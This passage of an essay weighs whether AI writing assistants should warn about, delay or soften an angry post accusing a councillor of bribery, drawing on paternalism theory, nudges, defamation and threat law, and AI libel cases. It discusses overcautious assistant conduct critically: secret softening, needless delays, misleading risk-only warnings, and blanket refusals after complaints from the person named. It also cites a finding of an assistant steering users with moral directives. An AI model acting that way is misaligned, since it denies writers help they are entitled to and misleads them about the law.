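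"Disgrace" is different because the resident knows what it means. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who would correct only a person's mistakes about how to achieve their own goals, from strong paternalists, who would also override the goals. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who tries to jump from a window because he expects to float, but not one who does it because he values spontaneity. If the resident wants to express contempt for Holt, a calmer word wouldn't serve that goal better.

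### Is an angry choice less voluntary?

A delay makes more sense if a writer is too angry to heed a warning. One of the Facebook users who regretted a post already knew it would hurt someone and "just didn't care" at the time. More information wouldn't have helped this person, but an hour's wait might have.

Extreme rage can surely make a choice less voluntary. Ordinary anger is less like ignorance or derangement, because an angry person may know exactly what they are doing and why. Choosing differently the next day doesn't prove the first choice was involuntary. People also choose differently when they are cheerful, and nobody thinks a generous tip left in a good mood was involuntary. The resident has also written four clear sentences, opened another program and asked for an edit, which suggests a fair amount of self-control.

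Treating anger as a sign of impaired judgement is risky in politics because it would mostly be people with a grievance who had to prove that they meant what they wrote. Calm is not evidence of an informed choice either. Someone who calmly repeats a rumour about Holt knows less than someone who is furious after reading the council's accounts.

A similar problem affects research on vulnerable users. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes vulnerability as situational, arising when a person attributes distress to the absence of something external. Its full definition also includes comparing oneself with others and seeking confirmation, so it doesn't necessarily cover the resident. But a developer who borrowed only the first part could easily classify political grievances as vulnerability, including that of the resident, who is upset about a library that really is missing.

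*John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist* discusses a second use of "soft," in which paternalism is softer the less it burdens the person choosing. A 24-hour hold could be soft in Feinberg's sense, because it only checks whether the writer means the message. But it could be quite hard in the second sense if the council votes tonight, because the resident's message would arrive too late to influence the vote.

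### Nudges and the Civility Check

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. They argue that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that designers can help by changing how they present the options. Such a change is called a nudge if it alters behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, a company can enrol workers in a pension plan and let them opt out.

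Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some influence is unavoidable, because a designer has to present the choices somehow. The same applies to an assistant, which must either mention the accusation or say nothing about it. A resident who hears nothing may assume that the sentence is fine.

*Nudge* (2008) applies the idea to angry email with a "Civility Check", which is quoted at length in *Sunstein's Libertarian Paternalism is Really Just Paternalism* (2008), a critical post on the Technology Liberation Front blog. The basic version would detect an uncivil email and ask whether the writer "really and truly" wanted to send it. A stronger version would hold the email for 24 hours unless the writer completed a tedious task, such as entering a Social Security number and a grandfather's birth date, or solving an irritating maths problem. People could choose the stronger version, or it could be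 the default.

The stronger version hardly qualifies as a nudge when it is on by default, since Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to be easy to avoid. It isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition if the writer chooses to switch it on.

The basic version is easier to defend, and it can appeal to people who don't favor paternalism. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, notes that an antipaternalist can still approve of some nudges, such as allergen warnings. But an allergen warning states a fact about the food, whereas "this appears to be an uncivil email" is a judgement about tone. A note that the resident's second sentence alleges bribery is closer to the allergen warning.

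Critics object that many nudges are manipulative, either because people don't notice them or because they work by exploiting poor reasoning. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level relies on people's tendency to take whatever is in front of them. An assistant would do something similar if it put the calmer version first, labelled it "Recommended" and counted on the writer to accept it without comparing the two. It could avoid this objection by giving a reason for the change. Being open about a nudge may not weaken it. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default, and why the researchers had chosen it, didn't reduce its effect.

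*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots for patients, gives examples that separate nudges from manipulation. In these examples, a chatbot may ask "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?", but it may not invent a statistic about how other patients behave or tell patients that they are failing their families. A writing assistant that said "Most people regret messages like this" would also be inventing a claim, because nobody knows how often people regret such messages.

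People's views of manipulation also depend on their politics. Dworkin describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left mostly supported nudges when the example had a liberal aim and opposed the same nudges when the example had a conservative aim. People on the right did the reverse. So Holt's supporters might well see a calming prompt on the resident's post as neutral help, while her opponents might see it as interference.

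Another objection is that nudges are disrespectful. On a Kantian view, adults have a right to make their own decisions, including bad ones, and overriding them for their own benefit treats them as less than rational. Dworkin adds that if being respected as an independent agent is part of a person's good, a benefit that comes from overriding them is worth less than it appears. This counts strongly against softening the resident's message without telling them, but only weakly against a note that gives them a reason and leaves the decision to them.

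The most damaging objection here is that designers don't know people's aims. A nudge is supposed to help people reach their own goals, and the pension example works because most workers want some money in retirement. The resident might want to remove Holt, reopen the library, rally the neighbours or put their contempt on record. A calmer post may help with one of these and hinder another. The critical blog post raised the questions of who would set the rules of civility and whether the system would understand sarcasm between friends. Current models handle sarcasm better than 2008 software did, but this doesn't make the resident's aim clear.

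### Conly's case for compulsion

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges often don't go far enough. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that people so often make mistakes in pursuing their own goals that governments should sometimes compel them, for example by banning cigarettes. She thinks we overvalue the freedom to make choices that defeat our own purposes. She also doubts that nudging is more respectful than a law, since a law is at least open about what it does.

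Conly requires that a coercive measure serve the person's own long-term ends, that it work, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that it be the most efficient way to prevent the mistake. An enforced delay on angry political messages would have difficulty meeting all four conditions. The assistant seldom knows the writer's ends, the evidence on pauses is mixed, a late message can be useless, and a sentence about the accusation may do more good than a day's wait. So even a defender of coercive paternalism has little reason to support holding back the Holt draft.

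### When friction is for someone else

Many of the reasons for adding friction are about protecting others rather than the writer. A false bribery claim could damage Holt, rude posts could make the neighbourhood group unpleasant, and an ugly screenshot could embarrass the AI company. Adding friction for any of these reasons isn't paternalistic, but each reason needs its own justification.

Of the reasons for adding friction, protecting Holt from a serious false accusation is the easiest to defend, because Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others (the next section covers the law). Sparing her feelings is a much weaker reason, since a politician who faces re-election has to accept that some voters will think her a disgrace. Improving political debate in general is an even weaker reason to slow down one resident who only asked for help with a post.

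Some people may also want to improve the resident's character. Dworkin calls this moral paternalism, and distinguishes it from the view that certain conduct is wrong regardless of whom it affects. Either could motivate a prompt about civility, though the resident didn't ask an editor for either.

An assistant should therefore give the real reason for its friction. It can reasonably tell the resident "You could face a legal claim over this sentence" to protect the resident, or "This would be unfair to Holt if it isn't true" to protect Holt. But a developer who is worried about Holt misleads the resident by talking only about the resident's peace of mind.

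### Asking in advance to be stopped

A writer can also tell an assistant, "Stop me when I'm angry." If the assistant later holds back a heated email, it is doing what the writer asked, much as a casino does when it turns away a gambler who asked to be banned. Holding the email back respects the writer's choice more than ignoring the instruction would.

The question is harder when the writer changes their mind. Suppose the resident sets up a one-hour delay in January, then writes in March, "I'm not angry, send it now." If the assistant always obeys the newer instruction, the delay won't work when the resident wanted it to. But if the assistant never does, the resident is bound by the January decision even though they may have since learned something new, such as the date of a vote.

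Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether limiting freedom now is justified if it protects freedom later. Mill thought nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, which can be read as support for such limits. Dworkin argued in *Paternalism* that valuing free choice still leaves room for some paternalism. But an angry email rarely threatens anyone's future freedom on that scale, so this reasoning gives the January instruction no special authority. It would be better for the resident to decide in January how the override should work, for example by requiring them to retype one sentence or by exempting messages about a meeting that day.

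Advance consent also has to be genuine. Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that clicking "I agree" on terms nobody could sensibly read creates only an illusion of consent. A writer hasn't requested a delay that was hidden in an app's terms of service or switched on by an employer. A writer who asked for help with anger also hasn't agreed to a delay whenever a classifier wrongly flags harmless text, such as a song title, as a threat.

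### What a good editor would do

A freelance copy-editor who read the Holt draft would probably correct it, write "Can you support this?" beside the second sentence and return it. Few writers would call that paternalistic, and many would be annoyed to learn later that the editor had noticed the problem and kept quiet. The comparison supports an assistant that raises concerns after doing the work, but not one that delays the work.

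*SIGMA* (2026), on training models from a written specification, includes a similar principle. If a request carries risks the person may not have considered, the model should make them clear "and then respect their choice". *Adaptive Capitulation* warns that overriding people erodes trust and encourages workarounds, while uncritical compliance neglects a duty of care. It argues that existing methods leave the options in between largely unspecified. One such option is a query in the margin, as a copy-editor would write.

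A newspaper editor is a less suitable model because an assistant in a chat window doesn't publish what it helps write. An editor who cuts an accusation or holds an article for a day acts on behalf of a newspaper that will publish the article and answer for it.

An AI assistant also differs from a human editor in scale. An editor who dislikes the word "disgrace" affects a few dozen writers, who can find another editor. If one company trains its assistant to query the word, millions of people may see the same objection, and a whole country's political language could become slightly milder without anyone having decided that it should. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies, democratic institutions or some combination have the standing to define human flourishing when AI systems aim to promote it, and who has a right to accountability if such systems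 fail or disadvantage some groups. These open questions are a reason for companies to keep their assistants' default comments narrow.

Some people may also treat an assistant's comment as more than advice. Sharma and colleagues found long conversations in which Claude repeatedly told users what they "should" and "must" do about matters such as spending and dating. Users asked "is this okay", accepted its moral judgements and adopted its language. A single note on a post is much milder, but someone used to asking an AI for permission may take "This may come across as hostile" as an instruction not to send it.

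*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI systems ask open-ended questions instead of steering people towards a fixed answer, so that people form their own judgements. An assistant following this approach could ask, "What do you want this post to achieve?" and use the answer to judge which version might help. The Civility Check's question about whether someone "really and truly" wants to send an email doesn't fit the approach, because it makes the desired answer obvious. Even a good question takes time, though, and a resident who only wants the commas checked shouldn't have to discuss political strategy first.

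### Could a law require friction?

Frischmann and Benesch go further than most supporters of friction by proposing that governments require it. They argue that companies have made digital services so easy to use that people click, share and agree without thinking, and that some friction would give people time to exercise free will. They model their proposal on the speed bump, which slows every driver but leaves the road open.

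They compare examples of friction by asking what kind it is, how it affects people, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies and who controls it. The last two questions are the most awkward for a writing assistant. A prompt about angry drafts depends on what each person has written, and a private company decides what counts as angry, whereas a speed bump is the same for every driver and a local authority is responsible for it.

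In the United States, that difference could decide whether courts uphold a law. The First Amendment allows reasonable rules about the time, place and manner of speech if their justification doesn't depend on the speech's content, they are narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and they leave people ample other ways to communicate. Frischmann and Benesch think a delay on all messages between strangers could count as content-neutral, though it might fail for other reasons. They write that a legal requirement for warnings like TikTok's notice about sensitive videos would not, because the content triggers the notice. A law requiring assistants to slow down angry political drafts would have the same problem.

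The First Amendment doesn't stop a company from adding such prompts voluntarily, but the principle is still a useful warning. A public authority that slowed down only angry complaints about councillors would look as if it were protecting councillors. A company whose assistant did the same would affect the complaints similarly, whatever its motive.

Neutral friction, which applies whatever a message says, has a better record, at least by one company's account. WhatsApp let people forward a message to only one chat at a time once it had already been forwarded many times, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%. *Fact and Friction* confirmed many of the company's claims about how the limits work but also found many ways around them. The limits affect how far a message travels, which a writing assistant doesn't control.

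Frischmann and Benesch's analysis is more useful for judging an assistant's design. They criticise the iPhone's location settings for letting people turn tracking on with one touch but making them read a warning and confirm before turning it off. An assistant would have the same imbalance if the resident could accept the calmer post with one click but had to click through two warnings to keep the original. They also acknowledge that speed bumps slow ambulances and are harder on cars with poor suspension. Similarly, a delay on angry messages would hold up urgent ones, and would more often affect writers whose dialect a classifier mislabels as angry.

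### Where the best arguments fail

The best argument for making the resident wait is that a post that is still right tomorrow can usually go out then, but it is hard to take back once a hundred neighbours have read it. If anger is also stopping the resident from taking in a warning, an hour's delay protects the resident's own judgement and does very little harm.

This argument assumes that the assistant can recognise a hot state. But the assistant has only the text to go on. The resident may have written "I'm furious" after three weeks of calm thought, and somebody else may write a cold, grammatical letter in a rage. The argument also assumes that tomorrow's judgement deserves more weight than today's. That is reasonable for a writer who asked for a delay, but otherwise it is the assistant's opinion against the writer's. And if the vote is tonight, waiting means losing the chance to influence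 it.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) sets out two general arguments against paternalism that apply to friction. One is that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, even if it sometimes helps. The other is that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its consequences. Both arguments are stronger for political speech, because citizens need to be able to criticise officials in their own words, and a company that reaches millions of them is badly placed to judge which criticism is too angry.

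These are strong reasons not to delay the post, soften it in secret or make the resident justify being angry, but they don't show that the assistant should stay silent about the money. If the resident doesn't realise that the second sentence alleges bribery, posting it isn't a fully informed choice, and pointing this out helps the resident decide. Silence also isn't neutral once the assistant has edited the text, because a polished accusation may look better supported than it is.

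## What changes when the draft accuses or threatens a real person?

Only one of the four sentences in the Holt draft, the one about the money, would give Holt much chance in court. Her chance would depend on whether that sentence is true and what the resident knew when posting it, and very little on how angry the post sounds. But an assistant that discourages accusations too readily will protect officials who really did take money. The law treats threats differently, since a threat can be a crime even if it contains no false statement.

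### The draft, sentence by sentence

Courts word their definitions of defamation slightly differently. According to Judge Adams in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a plaintiff in Delaware must show that the statement was defamatory, that it referred to the plaintiff, that it reached a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and that it caused injury. The statement must also be false, though countries disagree about who must prove that.

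Courts would almost certainly treat "Councillor Holt is a disgrace" as opinion, even if it lowered her in some readers' eyes, because no witness or document could show whether it is true. But the US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that calling a statement an opinion is not enough to protect it. The case concerned a newspaper column suggesting that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" still implies that the speaker knows of lies Jones told, and a court can check whether he told them. An assistant that adds "in my view" to the claim about Brightwater Homes therefore gives the resident very little protection.

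That claim, "She took money from Brightwater Homes to close our library", is the dangerous one because it identifies Holt, will reach the neighbours, and accuses an elected official of corruption. Anyone could look up whether Holt received money from the company and whether she voted to close the library. But by writing "to", the resident also claims that she voted that way because of the money, which could be false even if she took the money and voted for the closure.

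The last two sentences contain nothing Holt could disprove, so changing them doesn't improve the resident's legal position. The assistant also weakened them the most when it toned down the draft.

### How polishing can make an accusation worse

Courts consider how an ordinary reader would understand a statement, and its style affects that. In *Milkovich*, the judges looked for loose, figurative or exaggerated language that would show readers not to take the column literally, and found none. A post in capital letters that calls Holt a crook, a vampire and the worst thing to happen to the town since the flood has plenty of such language. If an editor deletes the insults about the vampire and the flood but keeps the accusation about the payment, readers have less reason to think the writer was ranting.

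The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Stocker v Stocker* (2019). A woman had written on Facebook that her former husband "tried to strangle" her. The trial judge looked up the verb in a dictionary and concluded that she was accusing him of trying to kill her. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people scroll quickly through Facebook and don't study a casual post for its exact meaning. A court may read a resident's post more strictly if it looks like a press release.

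That adds to the risk of the calmer version, in which Holt "accepted a payment" in return for closing the library. Expressing regret doesn't help either. "I was saddened to learn that Councillor Holt accepted money to close our library" makes the same accusation, and "to learn" suggests somebody has established that it's true.

Assistants also tend to add "allegedly" or "reportedly". English law generally treats a person who repeats an allegation as having made it, so the adverb alone is no defence. "Reportedly" may also be untrue, because a claim heard only from a neighbour at a bus stop hasn't been reported.

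### What Holt would have to prove

Holt would find it hardest to win a defamation suit in the United States. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out a $500,000 award to an Alabama official over a civil rights advertisement that contained several factual errors. It held that a public official suing over criticism of official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice does not mean ill will, so showing that the resident loathes Holt would not be enough to prove it.

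Later cases made the test even harder to meet. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence. Recklessness means the speaker had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to investigate isn't enough. A resident who honestly believed what the neighbour said would probably win the case, though perhaps only after paying a lawyer.

This means an assistant's question can produce evidence against the user. Suppose the assistant asks "How do you know?" and the resident types "I don't, but she looks the type." If the resident then posts the accusation unchanged, Holt's lawyers would want to use that conversation. A developer would not necessarily make everyone safer by removing the question, because American courts can also treat a deliberate effort to avoid the truth as evidence of actual malice, and a resident who realizes before posting that the accusation is unsupported can still change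 it.

English law protects the resident less. Under the Defamation Act 2013, Holt would first have to show that the post had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. A bribery claim read by a hundred voters just before an election might meet that test, while the same words in an email to one friend probably wouldn't. If she succeeded, the resident would have to prove that the accusation is substantially true or rely on another defence.

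Honest opinion is one such defence. The resident must have expressed an opinion and indicated its basis, at least in general terms. An honest person must also have been able to hold that opinion on facts that existed at the time. "She took money to close our library" isn't an opinion, so it doesn't qualify. "Holt is a disgrace for voting to close the library after accepting a donation from the developer" could qualify if the vote and the donation both happened.

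The Act also protects statements on matters of public interest if the writer reasonably believed that publishing them was in the public interest. Whether that belief was reasonable depends partly on what the writer did to check the claim. An English resident could therefore lose a case over an unverified rumour that might not make an American resident liable, so asking the writer about sources is more useful in England.

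Insults are generally legally harmless, except in Germany. Section 188 of its criminal code punishes public insults against people in political life more severely than other insults, if they relate to the person's role and could seriously hinder their public work. A 2021 reform extended the section to ordinary insults and made clear that it covers local politicians. The maximum sentence is three years in prison for an insult and five for a damaging factual claim that the speaker can't show to be true.

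German courts have to weigh such cases against freedom of expression, and they allow harsh criticism of how officials use their power, so they would probably allow "disgrace". But in 2024 police searched a Bavarian man's home over an image that called the economy minister, Robert Habeck, a "Schwachkopf", roughly "moron". If an assistant knows the resident lives in Bavaria, it has a reason to mention a crude insult that it wouldn't have if the resident lived in Boston.

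### An extra line about Holt's house

Suppose the resident adds a fifth sentence: "If she wins again, we'll be waiting outside her house."

American law protects a good deal of violent-sounding political talk. At a rally in Washington in 1966, an 18-year-old said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that this was political hyperbole, not a true threat. He was speaking in a political debate, the remark depended on an event he said would never happen, and the crowd laughed. The same probably applies when a neighbour jokes in a group chat, "If she wins again, I'll throw her in the duck pond."

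The line about the house is more worrying. It mentions Holt's home, suggests that several people will come, and contains no joke. It could conceivably refer to a peaceful protest. The assistant can tell the resident how the line reads and ask what they mean, but it shouldn't improve the wording, because a calmer, better punctuated version such as "Should Councillor Holt be re-elected, we will be waiting outside her home" is more frightening.

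Whether a threat is a crime also depends on what the writer understood. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. To convict him, Colorado had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to show he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his messages as threatening violence. England's newer offence of sending threatening communications, which covers threats of death or serious harm, likewise requires intent or recklessness.

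A writer who has read "Holt could take this as a threat of violence" would struggle to claim later, as a possible defence, that this never occurred to them. But the warning also gives them a chance to avoid frightening Holt and committing a crime. If they mean a protest, the assistant can suggest "Join us outside the town hall at noon on Saturday."

An assistant can judge threats better than accusations. It can't tell from the draft whether Brightwater Homes paid Holt, but it can see most of what makes the extra line alarming. This is a reason for it to decline to edit a line that still reads as a threat after the writer explains it, while helping with the other four sentences.

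### Is the AI company liable too?

The resident is responsible for what they post, even if the assistant chose the words. It is much less clear whether Holt could also sue the company behind the assistant, because the best-known defamation cases concern statements that an AI allegedly invented.

| Case | What the AI allegedly produced | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A false summary saying that a radio host faced a fraud and embezzlement suit | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
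| Starbuck v. Meta | A claim that an activist joined the January 6 riot at the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Claims of sexual assault, a criminal record and more | Motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A claim that an author was serving a life sentence for murder | Amended complaint filed in October 2026 |
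| Two Munich publishers v. Google | Claims linking the publishers to scams | Temporary injunction, which Google contests |

OpenAI won the Walters case partly because the only person who read the false summary, a journalist, admitted that he hadn't believed it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes this admission and notes that ChatGPT had warned users that it sometimes gets things wrong. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) stresses the finding about what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have concluded. Neither the disbelief nor the warning carries over well to the Holt post, because the neighbours would see it under the resident's name with no warning about AI errors, and some would believe it.

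Most of the newer American cases have survived early attempts to end them, but that doesn't mean the plaintiffs will win. Adams let Starbuck's suit against Google continue because he could possibly succeed, which is all that Delaware requires at that stage. She even accepted, for the moment, that a chatbot might have been right when it told Starbuck that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) singled out this "sensational" theory of actual malice. Claims Journal (2026) noted that Adams left the novel questions about AI for later.

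The other cases are no more conclusive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the judge in Keene's case let part of it proceed because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Wolf River may have the strongest claim, since it isn't a public figure and says that customers cancelled contracts, one of them worth $150,000. But the January ruling, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), decided only which court would hear the case. Meta's settlement set no precedent. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta also hired Starbuck as an adviser on political bias, and that as of late 2025 no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

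A claim by Holt over an edited draft would face obstacles that these plaintiffs didn't. The assistant returns the text only to the resident who made the accusation, so the harm comes later, when the resident posts it. Holt would also have to prove actual malice by the people responsible for publishing the statement, as Adams explains, but no employee is likely to have read the draft in the few seconds it took to edit.

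### When does an edit become the company's own words?

In the United States, the company would probably also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which an online service isn't treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that the law probably doesn't cover falsehoods a chatbot composes. He returned to the subject after the Starbuck ruling, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). But the resident composed the accusation against Holt, so Volokh's argument doesn't settle whether Section 230 covers the edited draft.

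The usual test for losing Section 230 immunity is whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting spelling or trimming for length doesn't count. An editor who deletes "not" from "Jim Jones is not a murderer" would probably lose the immunity, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Online Activities Not Covered by Section 230*, but the project says it is unclear where the line falls between these cases.

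The closest ruling on AI editing, *Bouck v. Meta*, is about fraud. Investors said scammers had used Meta's advertising tools to lure them into buying a Chinese penny stock. One tool generates variations on an advertiser's message. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, recounts that a Reuters journalist tested the tool with a line about making 10% a week. The tool returned that line and added new ones, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". In March 2026 a federal judge in California held that, if the investors' allegations were true, Meta had created some of the false statements itself and couldn't claim immunity for them.

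In June the same judge dismissed the case because a federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the March ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model repeats from the user but not text it adds.

On that reading, a company whose assistant only fixes the commas in the Holt draft faces little legal risk. If the assistant writes that Holt "secretly accepted a bribe", it has added two claims of its own. The wording "accepted a payment in return for closing the library" falls in between, because the draft already made the charge but the assistant made it more definite. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, accepts that language models can contribute materially to unlawful speech but expects such cases to be rare.

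*Bouck* is an imperfect guide, because Meta also showed the advertisements to the public, whereas a chatbot gives its text back to the writer. The judge also thought that anyone glancing at those advertisements would suspect fraud, so a jury could infer that Meta knew. But a claim that a councillor took money from a developer isn't obviously false, and may be true.

There is no Section 230 outside the United States. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes how the Munich court treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content, partly because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google disputes the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court's reasoning applies much better to claims an AI invents than to a draft it edits, unless its edits add a connection the writer hadn't made.

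The assistant can leave the wording of the accusation alone, correct the rest and ask about the evidence separately. This is the edit most faithful to the resident's request, and for now it is probably also the safest for the company.

### Asking for the source

A useful form of friction is a short question about the facts, such as "Was this a declared donation or a secret payment, and where did you find out?" Answering it improves the post, unlike answering "Are you sure you want to send this?" Wikipedia's newcomers responded well to a similar request for a source.

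The assistant can then separate what the resident can document from what they infer. The figures and dates in the examples below are invented.

| What the resident has | Wording the assistant could offer |
|---|---|
| A register entry and the minutes of the vote | "Councillor Holt declared £2,000 from Brightwater Homes in January. In March she voted to close our library. I think the money bought her vote." |
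| An email in which Holt promises her vote for money | "I have an email in which Councillor Holt offers Brightwater Homes her vote for £2,000. That is corruption." |
| A neighbour's word | "Councillor Holt should publish every payment she has had from Brightwater Homes. She voted to close our library, and we deserve to know." |
| Only the vote | "Councillor Holt is a disgrace. She voted to close our library." |

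All four versions can keep "I'm furious and you should be too. Vote her out in May." The first version still accuses Holt of selling her vote, but it gives the basis for the charge, so readers can decide whether a declared donation proves anything. That helps under *Milkovich*, where the risk comes from implying undisclosed facts, and it gives an English resident a much better chance of relying on the honest opinion defence. It is also more persuasive, at least to neighbours who want evidence.

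None of this wording is guaranteed to protect the writer. Mentioning a donation alongside a vote can suggest bribery even if the writer never uses the word, and so can asking a question. English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. A resident who demands answers instead of alleging guilt would have less to prove, but may still have to justify the suspicion.

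If the assistant goes beyond editing and searches for evidence, it should also give the resident a link to the register and let the resident read the entry. Otherwise it might report that "council records show a payment" when they don't. Google's AI allegedly made this kind of error about Wolf River, citing sources that didn't contain the claim.

Some accusations are better sent to an authority than posted in a neighbourhood group. A resident who suspects bribery but can't document it can write to the council's monitoring officer, who deals with complaints about councillors' conduct in England, or to the police. The law generally protects an honest complaint to the proper authority even if it turns out to be wrong. If the assistant suggests these routes instead of deleting the sentence, the resident can still pursue the accusation.

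### When caution protects the guilty

People hide corruption, so the first to notice it seldom have documents. If an assistant helped only those who could prove their claims, it would mostly help people whose discoveries were already public. The Supreme Court raised this concern in *Sullivan*, reasoning that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of everything they wrote, they would hold back even true statements, because they might doubt they could prove them in court or fear the cost of trying.

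An assistant could have the same effect without a court being involved. A resident who reads "This may be defamatory" may well delete the sentence without knowing that an American official would need to prove actual malice, or that truth is a defence in England. A warning that mentions only the risk is therefore misleading about the law. "You can say this if you can back it up" is also short, and it is more accurate.

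Companies have a legal reason to make their assistants cautious, since they gain very little when an assistant helps one resident expose one councillor but may face an expensive lawsuit if the accusation is false. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that after the Munich ruling, AI search tools will stop naming businesses whenever they are unsure which one is meant. This is a trade columnist's forecast about search, but an editing tool could make a similar change, turning "Councillor Holt" into "some councillors" and "took money" into "has links with developers". The message would then cast suspicion on all the councillors instead of accusing one.

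Complaints from the people accused could make this worse. Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a company could be liable if it learns that its software regularly produces specific falsehoods about someone and doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it. Starbuck and Keene both rely heavily on having warned Google. This rule makes sense for falsehoods an AI invents, because only the company can correct them.

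Acting on complaints from the people named would work badly for accusations that users bring. If a user accused Councillor Holt of taking money from Brightwater Homes, she could write to the assistant's developer to deny it, and the developer would have no way to check. The easiest response would be to stop the assistant from editing any sentence that mentions Holt and Brightwater together. A councillor could send the same letter whether honest or corrupt, and would be far more likely to send it than a resident would be to object to the restriction.

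## How can this behaviour be trained and tested?

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to polish the Holt draft, leave the anger in and ask about the money. Training can probably produce roughly that behaviour, but immediate user ratings may reward the wrong thing. Even with a good detector, the assistant will comment on many drafts that don't need it. Public tests of how models handle politics mostly measure refusals and partisan bias, so they don't yet show which assistants edit angry drafts well.

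### Where the friction can sit

Four parts of a product can add friction, and they suit different jobs.

| Part | What it could do with the Holt draft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Ask about the money and leave "disgrace" alone | Developers can shape it only indirectly, through training |
| A system prompt | Tell the model to query unsupported accusations in every draft | The model may not follow it consistently |
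| A separate classifier | Score the draft and trigger a warning above a set level | It gives a score but no reason |
| The interface | Hold the email for an hour, or show how many people will get it | It treats very different messages alike |

A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Changing it is quick and can greatly affect the model's responses. SpeechMap, a volunteer-run project, tracks how models handle requests for help with controversial speech. xAI's models typically score above 90%, but the two versions of Grok 4 Fast at first scored about 78%. After xAI changed the system prompt and asked for a retest, they scored 94% and 98%. A company could add a line about civility just as quickly, possibly without its users ever knowing.

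A system prompt affects only the product that uses it. Anthropic puts some of its rules on political balance in the system prompt of its Claude app, but its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) notes that businesses building on the model don't have to follow them. The same model could therefore treat the Holt draft differently in the Claude app and in an email program. Training affects more products. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that restrictions in a model's weights are present in every copy of it, whereas restrictions in the surrounding software bind only one provider's service.

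Testers have to decide whether they are testing a model or a product. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, audited ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It switched off the cloud companies' safety filters to study the models alone. That made sense for its purpose, but a similar test would miss a calming prompt that an email company had added to its product.

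Putting friction in the settings lets users choose it. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes controls for adjusting ChatGPT's tone and says that some users prefer caution while others want directness. A setting such as "Tell me when I accuse someone without giving a source" would let the resident decide whether to have this check, which a hidden instruction doesn't.

### Training from written principles

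One way to train a model's judgement is to write down how it should behave and reward it for behaving that way. Anthropic calls its version character training. The company writes a list of traits, the model produces responses, and reinforcement learning rewards the responses that better match the traits.

The results depend on the wording, and some of Anthropic's published traits are a poor fit for the Holt draft. One begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". A model that applied this too broadly might hesitate over "Vote her out in May". According to another, the model's role "is to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". That would rightly discourage a lecture about "disgrace" but might also discourage a useful question about the money. Anthropic wrote these traits mainly for conversations in which Claude discusses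 politics itself, and it describes the list as experimental.

A trait for editing might read, "I keep the writer's tone and position. If a draft accuses someone without support, I mention it once, after the edit." The training examples would need to include the same accusation with and without a source. Otherwise the model might learn to comment whenever a draft contains the words "took money".

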